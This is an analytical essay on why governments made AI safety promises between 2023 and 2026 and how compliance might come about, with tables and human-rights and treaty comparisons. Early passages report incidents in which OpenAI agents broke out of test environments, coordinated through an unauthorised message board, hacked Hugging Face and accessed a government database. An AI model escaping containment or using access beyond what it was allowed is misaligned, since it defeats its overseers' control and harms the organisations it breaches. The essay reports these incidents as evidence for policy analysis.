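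The Paris signatories want the international network of safety institutes to help make evaluation results comparable across countries. Giving the network this work is more telling than listing earlier texts, a diplomatic habit that requires nothing of the signatories. Governments had founded the network to keep a promise they made at Seoul, and without it the signatories would have had to find or create another body for the task.

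Some of the pressure predates July. Besides the appeal for red lines, a group of former leaders, Nobel laureates and AI experts called for urgent government action in March 2026 (The Elders, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, 2026). The same month, ministers from Canada and Norway agreed to explore joint work on frontier models with safety as a founding principle, according to the Government of Norway's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026).

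The rival explanation is that the incidents frightened governments into acting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Employees and executives of AI companies were alarmed too. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that by the end of July more than 1,100 of them had asked for an international framework that could slow development.

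The leaders' own explanations favour this account. In the Call for Control, they cite AI systems that evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access, and warnings from scientists and executives. They mention neither Bletchley nor Seoul. The President of the Republic of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also cites warnings from the previous few weeks. Five days before the launch, Støre told a news agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he says the warnings led him to contact colleagues abroad.

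Timing is another problem for the spiral model. If each promise had helped critics win a stronger one, the wording on safety should have grown firmer from summit to summit. Instead, it weakened from Seoul to Paris and again from Paris to New Delhi, then became much firmer within months of the incidents. Seven months before the Call for Control, at least nine of the countries behind it had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention risk.

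The incidents better explain why governments acted when they did. Earlier texts may still have shaped what governments asked for, much as the Helsinki Final Act shaped Western governments' demands of Gorbachev. Independent evaluation and common testing methods were already in the Seoul texts. The promise to be able to shut down models in internal use looks more like a response to what happened in July. Incident reporting could have come from either source, because the G7 had already asked developers for it in its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct.

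Drafting records could distinguish between the two explanations. A draft from before July that already called for mandatory testing would support the spiral model, as would a note in which one government reminded a reluctant one of what it had endorsed at Bletchley. A speech would also help if a leader who had resisted such a text cited an earlier promise to explain the change. Norway and Finland have strong freedom of information laws, so researchers could request the papers, although officials can withhold diplomatic ones.

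Evidence published since then offers little support for the spiral model. On 12 November, three days after signing the Paris Call, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention Bletchley, the Call for Control or the Paris Call, and its last paragraph rules out any legal obligation. This is weak evidence against the model, since much of the statement concerns industry and defence.

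### Whether early signatories promised more

If early promises led governments to make firmer ones, the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 should be more likely than others to have signed in 2026.

| Text | Countries that endorsed it | Of these, original Bletchley countries (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 22 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 26 |
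| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 | 10 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | 5 |

At first sight, the Bletchley countries were more likely to sign the autumn texts. Thirteen of the 28, or 46%, signed at least one, compared with 11 of the other 165 UN members, or 7%. The rate was higher still among the ten countries whose leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration, where all but Italy, South Korea and the United States signed.

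The comparison has the same flaw as early studies of human rights treaties. The countries Britain invited to Bletchley were mostly rich, populous or active in AI, and they might have signed in 2026 even if that summit had never taken place.

Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed the Call for Control (all but Sweden and Lithuania), a higher rate than among the Bletchley countries, although none of the eight had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in its own name. Being a neighbour of Norway and Finland seems to have predicted a signature better than an earlier promise did. However, the EU had endorsed Bletchley, so its members in the region had an indirect link to the declaration.

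The United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from strict rules, also fit the theory badly. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations but signed neither of the firmer texts that followed.

The companies' record is similar. Of the 16 that made the original Seoul commitments, listed in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on the Dutch list for Paris. Mistral has now promised to disclose its models' known risks, but by July 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. A journalist who wanted to test rhetorical entrapment on a signatory of the Paris Call could start with that missing framework.

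## Which conditions for compliance hold for AI

Only two of the AI promises made since 2023 have clearly led their makers to answer critics in the promise's own terms, and neither was a declaration by a group of governments. The table rates each promise on the four steps of entrapment and on whether it was a tactical concession, meaning that it required little of its maker, was made under pressure, and came from a party that had not yet accepted the norm.

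| Promise | Low cost | Under pressure | Norm not yet accepted | Clear standard | Critics cite it | Answer in its terms | Conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Weakly | Mostly no | Barely | Rarely | In part, in Britain | No |
| Seoul texts (governments), 2024 | Yes | No sign | Mostly no | Only on thresholds | Rarely | In part, in Britain | No |
| Seoul commitments (companies), 2024 | At first | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, from Google | Perhaps slightly |
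| UN General Assembly texts, 2024 | Yes | Not on safety | Unclear | In one sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Labour's promise of a law, 2024 | Fairly, at first | No | Unclear | Yes, with no date | Often | Yes, until December 2026 | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | No sign | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | No sign | Yes, for the United States | No | No | No | No |
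| Call for Control, September 2026 | Mostly | No | No | In part | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Mostly | In part | Unclear | In part | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Burnham's G20 plan, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part | Mostly | Yes | Too early | Too early |

The promises that got furthest were poor examples of tactical concessions. Labour promised a law without being forced to, yet critics kept ministers explaining themselves for two years. Labour's promise and the companies' promises at Seoul each set a clear standard, and critics could blame a specific party or company for missing it. Burnham's plan best fits the definition of a tactical concession, but it is only a week old.

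A clear standard does not make a government comply. The revised spiral model's five scope conditions offer some guide to which governments might:

| | United States | China | Britain | EU | States without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable | Varies |
| State capacity | Fairly high | High | Skilled testers, few powers | Legal powers, untested skills | Mostly low |
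| Control over the conduct | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak | Moderate | Very weak |
| Material vulnerability | Low | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Social vulnerability | Low | Moderate | High | Fairly high | Varies |

### Regime type and state capacity

Risse and Börzel note that in the 1999 case studies of authoritarian governments, better human rights records almost always followed a change of regime, with Morocco the one exception. This makes it unlikely that critics will hold China's present government to an AI declaration. Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that legal protections in China last only until they conflict with Communist Party control. (He is a philosopher at Harvard, not the Thomas Risse who helped create the spiral model.) The Chinese government may still restrict dangerous models because it fears them, which would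 not be rhetorical entrapment.

The United States, Britain and the EU's members are democracies, so courts and shaming should work better there. But courts need a law to apply. American judges and legislators could act on torture because the country had ratified a treaty and made torture abroad a crime. No AI declaration gives them anything similar. The EU has passed its own law, the AI Act, but Britain has no equivalent. Mathias Risse writes that corporate lobbying has blocked US federal laws on privacy, data protection and platforms for more than two decades.

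States without frontier AI developers vary too widely, from Norway to the United Arab Emirates, for one judgement to fit them all. They include most partly democratic states, where Simmons found that human rights treaties improved conduct most, but these states have no frontier company whose conduct a promise could change. Most frontier development takes place in the United States, a long-established democracy, and China, a stable autocracy. She found that treaties changed conduct least in these two types of state.

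State capacity is less of an obstacle for the big powers. Risse and Börzel use "limited statehood" for any territory or policy area in which a government cannot enforce its decisions, so a strong state can still be weak in a new field such as AI. The United States has a federal testing centre and most of the leading companies, although Mathias Risse reports that safety research at its standards agency has been disrupted and has lost funding. He writes that China has the practical power to make and enforce rules for its developers.

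Britain's AI Security Institute has experienced testers, but it cannot demand access to any model. The EU does have legal powers over companies, but Mathias Risse describes concern about whether national authorities will have the expertise and resources to supervise sophisticated systems. He also writes that lower-income countries face the highest risks with the least institutional protection, and proposes an international fund to help them.

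### Who promises and who has to comply

Governments have complied relatively well with the norm against the death penalty. Risse and Börzel report that Simmons attributes this to public authorities carrying out executions centrally, which makes them easy to monitor. Frontier AI looks like a much harder case, because companies have to change their conduct to fulfill promises that governments make.

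China comes closest to central control. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities have their own, somewhat looser AI rules, but Mathias Risse points out that the central government authorised these zones and can redirect them. The American government has chosen to control less. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies set up their own safety controls. California has passed rules for large developers, but Congress has not.

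Britain and the states without developers have to influence companies that are mostly controlled from abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to an American company. The EU depends on foreign companies too, but it can shut them out of a very large market. Mathias Risse thinks the threat of exclusion works best when companies badly want to stay and regulators can see what they are regulating. The threat is therefore stronger for a product on sale than for a model still in training.

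One practical advantage for AI is that a handful of companies train most of the leading models, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than if they were checking every police station for torture. Risse and Börzel add that companies with long supply chains find it harder to comply with labour and social norms. A frontier developer trains its own models, so it cannot blame a distant contractor for skipping a safety test. But this advantage mostly disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then run or alter the model.

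### Pressure for and against the norm

In the human rights cases, the foreign governments that applied pressure usually supported the norm, but with AI the strongest outside pressure may oppose it. Britain depends on American models, investment and trade, and its business secretary cited the possible loss of access to models as a reason not to legislate. Human rights researchers expect materially vulnerable states to be more likely to comply, but Britain's vulnerability gives it a reason to avoid binding rules.

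The EU is less exposed to the same pressure because companies want its customers, but it is not immune. Most frontier models come from the United States or China, and Mathias Risse notes that the data centres and specialised chips are also concentrated outside Europe. Poorer states often have to buy from one of these two countries. Risse argues that the AI surveillance systems China exports to other governments bring with them a model of government with few protections for rights.

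Neither China nor the United States has much to fear from material pressure. Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone would make China comply with a human rights norm, even if the whole world imposed them. Sanctions alone probably wouldn't make the United States comply either, since its companies supply many of the governments that might want to punish it.

Social vulnerability varies more among states. The United States has a counterargument to AI safety norms, as it did for a time to the norm against torture. Michael Kratsios made this argument in New Delhi when he said that a focus on safety protects established companies. An administration that believes this can take criticism of its safety record as a sign that its policy is right.

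According to Risse and Börzel, governments that want to improve their standing may be more open to pressure, but only if the audience they want to impress cares about the norm. China wants recognition as an AI power, especially from developing countries, but those countries have mostly asked it for technology and training. India had a similar reason to talk about access in New Delhi. Neither China nor India is likely to lose much standing with developing countries over a missing safety test.

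Britain is the larger power most exposed to shaming, because it hosted the first summit and Burnham wants to broker a global agreement. The EU also wants to lead, and Mathias Risse calls it the most serious of the three big regulators about protecting human rights, so critics can embarrass it by pointing to weak enforcement. Among states without frontier AI developers, Norway has invited the same scrutiny by campaigning for the Call for Control. Most of the others have said too little about frontier AI for critics to shame them over it.

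### One word for different things

The spiral model also assumes that people know roughly what the norm forbids. Treaty law has defined torture since 1984, but governments have not agreed on a definition of AI safety. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that governments use the word "safety" to mean different things. They analysed official policy texts published by the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, and scored how closely other terms were tied to "safety". A score of 0 means two terms appear together no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

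| | Terms most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view, coordination fails because governments regulate different things under one name, not because their values differ. If so, a government accused of neglecting "safe AI" could defeat the accusation by listing everything it has done under its own meaning of the phrase. China, for example, could point to its controls on what chatbots tell people.

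The evidence is uneven, however. Guo and Zhang counted words in a moving window of 15 terms, so each use of a word falls within 15 windows. Their tables list 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", which implies that each word occurs only once in the American texts they processed. "Stability" occurs at least nine times in the Chinese texts, and "health" at least 65 times in the European ones. The European result is much firmer, though part of it may come from a stock phrase in the AI Act, "health, safety and fundamental rights".

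The comparison has two further problems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the difference comes from translation. The American texts include President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked, so they are a poor guide to present policy. The study makes it plausible that governments mean different things by "safety", but it does not show how much those meanings differ.

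Vague norms can also become clearer after governments accept them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights banned torture in 1948 without defining it, and a treaty defined it 36 years later. Campaigners against cluster munitions started with a similarly vague phrase, "unacceptable harm", but within about a year they could show that the M85 submunition caused it.

AI campaigners would need an equally specific promise, and testing looks promising as its subject. Evaluation is already one of the ideas closest to safety in the Chinese texts, and American companies have agreed at the White House to outside review. A promise to let independent experts test a model before its release would be harder to reinterpret than a promise of safe AI.

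Compliance could still take a long time. Risse and Ropp found that the phases of the spiral model grew shorter between the 1960s and the 1990s. One likely reason is that later governments faced a norm that many others had already accepted. No strict rule on frontier AI is that widely accepted yet.

### Promises by companies

In the late 1980s and 1990s, human rights campaigners began to press companies as well as states, but companies have no standing in international law to sign human rights treaties. The UN's main substitute was a voluntary code called the Global Compact, which was easy to join and required very little reporting. The UN hoped that companies would improve by learning from one another and protecting their reputations. *Encouraging greater compliance* (Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz, 2013) examines whether membership changes what companies do or merely lets them "blue-wash" their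 image with the UN's logo.

The same question applies to the Seoul commitments, which are supervised even less than the Global Compact. The Compact at least removes members that stop sending in progress reports. Mistral and Zhipu published no safety framework but stayed on the Seoul list, so both kept whatever credit signing had earned them.

Risse and Ropp consider a company committed only if it states that it intends to treat at least a voluntary code as obligatory. The Seoul signatories met this condition on paper. But Anthropic and OpenAI later made their safety pledges depend partly on what competitors do, and a company that would drop a rule because a rival ignores it is hardly treating that rule as obligatory.

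Companies can be easier to shame than governments, because a bad reputation may cost them sales. According to Risse and Börzel, Shell suffered a serious loss of revenue after campaigners organised consumer boycotts over rights violations in Nigeria. Chatbot users can switch to another product about as easily as drivers can use another petrol station. Against Google in 2025, PauseAI UK relied on the signatures of parliamentarians, who had little power over the company, instead of a consumer boycott.

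*Business and human rights* (Deitelhoff and Wolf 2013) describes companies that go from violating norms to committing to them and even promoting them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they asked the UN Security Council for safeguards and narrow agreements. An executive who has campaigned for a rule will find it awkward to break that rule in public. But companies that help write the rules can also add exceptions for themselves, such as the words "where appropriate" in the Paris Call's promise on independent evaluation.

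Governments can pass laws for companies on their territory, as the EU and California have already done. The American and Chinese governments could therefore make companies in their countries comply with the declarations they sign, if they wanted to. Kenya and Rwanda, which also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, could do little about a model trained in California.

### Few victims to testify

Each petition from the church office in Santiago named a missing prisoner, and most had the backing of a family that wanted an answer. Nobody can file such a petition for the people a future AI model might kill. Those people do not know that they would be the victims, and they will never find out if governments act in time to prevent the deaths.

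This weakens the mechanism that Simmons found most important, in which people campaign for a right when they would gain enough from it to justify the effort. Suppose, as an invented example, that a testing law would cut each person's risk of death by one in 100,000. It would save about 680 lives on average in a country of 68 million people, but each person would gain so little that almost nobody would spend years campaigning for it, as a prisoner's mother might for her child.

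Scientists and company employees have partly taken the victims' place. They know more about the danger than most victims of repression could know about the secret police, but many depend on the companies for their pay.

Since July, critics have also been able to cite real incidents, with identifiable targets and a company, OpenAI, that has to explain them. These incidents are useful evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. But they caused far less harm than the catastrophes the Bletchley signatories warned of, and a reluctant government can still call them ordinary security failures.

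Outsiders also depend heavily on the companies for the facts. In Chile, by contrast, the church kept its own files, which the government could not edit. Mathias Risse wants governments to make companies report significant AI failures, as airlines must report safety incidents. This would give critics a record they could compare across companies and years.

### The change that would matter most

In the United States, compliance would be more likely if the government had more control over what AI companies do. Courts could enforce a federal law requiring outside tests before release, and no president could revoke it alone. Greater concern for the country's reputation would also help, but that concern could disappear at the next election, as it did when Trump replaced Biden.

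Judging by the human rights cases, a change of regime would probably matter most for compliance in China, but the drafters of an AI declaration can't plan for that. A change in social vulnerability is more realistic. China wants the support of developing countries, and if they began asking how it tests its models, officials would have a reason to give a proper answer.

Britain's main obstacle to compliance is its material dependence on the United States. If American law required testing, or if companies guaranteed access to their models, ministers would lose their main argument against a British law. They might still find another, but the remaining conditions for compliance are unusually good because Britain's critics are well organised and its leaders care what others think.

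The EU already has a law and a large market, but it also needs enough skilled people to examine the models that companies sell there. Without these people, it will have to rely on the companies' own paperwork.

States without frontier developers need some control over foreign companies, and few can get it alone. A company could easily give up one small market to avoid a test, but it would lose much more if many countries made the same test a condition of sale. Poorer countries would also need outside help with staff and equipment to check the results.

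## Many states with vague promises, or few with firm ones

Campaigners who want governments to control frontier AI must choose between seeking a text that almost any government will endorse, such as the one 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in 2026, and a demanding one that only a few will accept. Political scientists distinguish between an agreement's breadth, which is how many states join it, and its depth, which is how far it makes them depart from what they would have done anyway.

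### Why perfect compliance may mean little

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law noticed that states mostly keep their agreements, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that most violations come from ambiguous wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and that advice and assistance work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose their agreements and tend to choose ones they can easily keep.

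They compare counting kept promises to a school board member's count of mistakes at concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. A count of kept promises is similarly misleading unless we know how hard the promises were to keep.

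Their model of two states that agree to cut tariffs shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, a 5% cut holds if each state would answer cheating with two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders made a very easy promise on AI, which was to work together to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". In the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024), working with the G20 Research Group, checked whether members had kept this promise and gave all 19 countries and the EU the top score.

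A member earned +1 for promoting both cooperation and discussions, 0 for promoting cooperation alone and −1 for doing neither. Continuing an old effort counted, and a verbal affirmation could count too. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and the UN General Assembly's adoption of the American AI resolution by consensus, which every other G20 country had also joined.

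The researchers applied their published rules, and the score is probably correct. A government could have failed only by avoiding practically every international discussion of AI for 13 months. But the United States, China, Russia and Britain all received the same score, and it does not measure whether any of them made AI safer.

### The case for many states first

Most countries will live with AI built by companies elsewhere, and they have a fair claim to a say in the rules. A text written by a few governments also gives the others an excuse to ignore it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether China's talks with the United States were enough to govern AI worldwide, and he answered that the UN should be the main channel. China could not easily call a rule illegitimate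 if it had endorsed that rule at the UN.

Governments can also make a vague norm more precise later, as they did with torture and cluster munitions. Once they have accepted that people should oversee AI, negotiators can move on to what oversight requires.

Critics in many countries can also quote a broad text, including critics in the partly democratic states that an agreement among a few great powers would leave out. This is the weakest of the three arguments when applied to AI, because those states have no frontier developers and British critics have made little use of the summit texts.

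### The case for firm duties first

Firm duties work best when they concern something inspectors can see. Downs and colleagues describe how governments learned this with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where few people could observe it, and ships discharged between three and 30 times the legal limit, or more. Rules agreed in 1978 required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect.

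A promise to develop AI safely resembles the old discharge limit. A rule barring companies from selling a model without an outside tester's certificate would be closer to the rule on tanks, although it would not cover models that companies use only internally.

Firm agreements may also last longer. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

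An agreement can secure firm commitments by admitting only states that will rarely want to break them. This can work for trade, because committed free traders still have many barriers to remove among themselves. It works badly for frontier AI, because the governments most willing to accept strict rules tend to have no leading developer to restrain. The Call for Control has this problem. A firm agreement needs the United States or China, and preferably both, because each will worry about giving the other an advantage.

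### When states can promise different things

States may not always have to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one. Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off arises only when every member has to follow the same rule.

Suppose eleven states vote on a single pollution limit for all of them. The middle state decides the result, so the limit is the one the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest states take part, the third-strictest decides, and the limit is tighter. Adding reluctant members therefore weakens the rule.

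Gilligan then lets each state accept its own limit. In a worked example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty.

| Pollution under the treaty | All five join | The heaviest polluter stays out |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three similar states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
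| Heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

In this case, the broader treaty is also deeper. The heaviest polluter cuts its pollution by only a third, but this benefits the others so much that the three similar states accept larger cuts of their own.

The model depends on the generous assumption that the treaty fails unless every invited state accepts it. The heaviest polluter would be better off if the others made a treaty without it, because it would benefit from their cuts without making any. The United States could similarly benefit from other countries' precautions while accepting no duties itself.

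Countries could make different promises under an AI agreement. Those that host frontier developers could promise outside tests before release, those that make advanced chips could report large sales, and the rest could refuse to buy untested models for public services. Thresholds for severe risk are harder to vary by country. If a model is too dangerous to release in one country, it makes little sense to let a company release it from another. Governments would therefore need a common limit, which would bring back the trade-off between firm promises and wide participation.

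Advocates may also be able to add some kinds of depth without losing members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual view "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement can be deep in several ways. In their data on more than 200 environmental treaties, specific duties reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased it. This suggests that negotiators give up too much when they drop reporting and review just to gain signatures. (States may of course accept monitoring readily because the treaties ask for so little.)

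### Agreements that began weakly

The ozone regime is the best example of a shallow agreement that deepened. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Every UN member has since joined.

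Downs and colleagues judged that the Montreal Protocol was shallow at first, since most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified it. It became more demanding later, helped by cheaper substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its members could also tighten existing limits by vote, without negotiating a new treaty, and they gave poorer countries more time and money. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a cheap substitute.

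Advocates of breadth should be careful with this example, because the protocol began with the countries that mattered most and the others joined later. According to Gilligan, it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals.

The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution is a less encouraging precedent. Some scholars admired it as a success for networks of experts, but Downs and colleagues write that governments reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and provided no way to enforce the few remaining targets. By the mid-1990s, pollution had increased and fishing crews were widely ignoring a European limit on drift nets.

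Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group discourages depth in a first trade agreement because its members want different things, but they expect this effect to disappear in follow-up agreements. The AI summits have not followed that pattern so far. Endorsements rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi while the wording on safety became weaker, although the change of government in Washington may explain the weaker wording better than the growth in endorsements does.

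### Where the AI instruments stand

The EU AI Act imposes the firmest obligations of any existing instrument. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act does not itself require outside testers, and it applies mainly to models that companies put on the market in the EU's 27 countries.

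The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is broader and shallower. The organisation's members adopted it in May 2024, after negotiating it with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. China took no part. The convention binds the states that ratify it and requires them to report regularly on how they apply it. But each state can choose how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the convention to national security. President Biden's government signed for the United States in September 2024, but the convention does not bind the country unless it also ratifies.

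The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to hold a second dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because President Trump wanted it.

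Both governments would gain from avoiding a misunderstanding, so the channel needs little enforcement. It is also very vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not explained this, and had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who thinks one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

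The November talks produced broad principles. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As far as the public record shows, the two leaders did not define the guardrails or say what would count as a reportable incident. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes that dispute as unresolved.

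The promise on military decisions has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions and came from a different American president, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build on narrow agreements. But its word "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who approves a computer's choice in a few seconds is still involved.

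*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA helped to organise, would commit governments to more than any of these if adopted. Its signatories ask for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Because they are private individuals, the call binds no government, and governments had not agreed to it by early December.

| Instrument | States | Depth | United States and China |
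|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | 90 | Almost none | Both |
| Council of Europe convention | Dozens negotiated it | Binding if ratified, but flexible | United States signed |
| Call for Control | 20 | Asks for testing, without requiring it | Neither |
| Paris Call | 9 | Some specific voluntary promises | Neither |
| US-China channel | 2 | Little so far | Both |
| EU AI Act | 27 | Legal duties and fines | Neither, but it covers their companies in the EU |
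| Red lines appeal | None yet | Very high, if governments agreed | Neither |

These are judgements about depth on paper. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes this from depth in practice, which researchers have to estimate from what members do. Most of the AI instruments are too new for such estimates.

### Ninety states against three

A rough calculation can compare the two strategies. For each signatory, multiply its share of world frontier development (*s*) by the change in conduct the promise requires (*d*) and the chance that it keeps the promise (*k*). Then add up the results:

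value = sum of *s* × *d* × *k*

*d* runs from 0 (no change) to 100 (complete control of dangerous models). All the numbers here are invented, including the shares of frontier development, which are 75% for the United States, 20% for China, 2% for Britain and 3% for everyone else.

| Agreement | Share | Change | Chance of keeping it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague text, 90 states including the United States and China | 99% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
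| Firm text, United States, China and Britain | 97% | 40 | 30% | 11.6 |
| Firm text, three states without leading developers | 2% | 40 | 30% | 0.2 |

The firm agreement among the United States, China and Britain is worth about 13 times as much as the vague one, even though its members would probably break it. The vague agreement would be worth more only if their chance of keeping the firm one fell below about 2%.

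The ranking depends far more on which states sign. If the firm agreement's members are three states with no leading developers, it is worth less than the vague one. It is worth more only if its members account for more than about 7% of frontier development.

Advocates cannot choose the signatories, though. If they think there is less than an 8% chance that Washington and Beijing will sign a firm text, pursuing one has a lower expected value than pursuing the vague declaration. A 10% chance that the vague text later becomes a firm one would add about 1.2 to its expected value and raise the break-even point to roughly 18%. Nobody knows the real odds, but low estimates are reasonable when the US administration "totally rejects" global governance of AI.

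The formula treats each state's decision as separate, but the United States and China would each be much more likely to break a firm agreement if the other did. It also undervalues large markets. The EU has few frontier developers, but if its law reached companies responsible for half of frontier development, changed their conduct by 10 and had a 70% chance of working, it would be worth 3.5.

Advocates could also ask for something narrower than a firm treaty, such as an agreement between the United States and China on which AI incidents they must report to each other. If this changed their conduct by only 5 and they had a 60% chance of keeping to it, it would be worth about 2.9, three times as much as the 90-state declaration. It would also give critics in both countries a specific promise to quote after the next incident, although only American critics could safely quote it in public.
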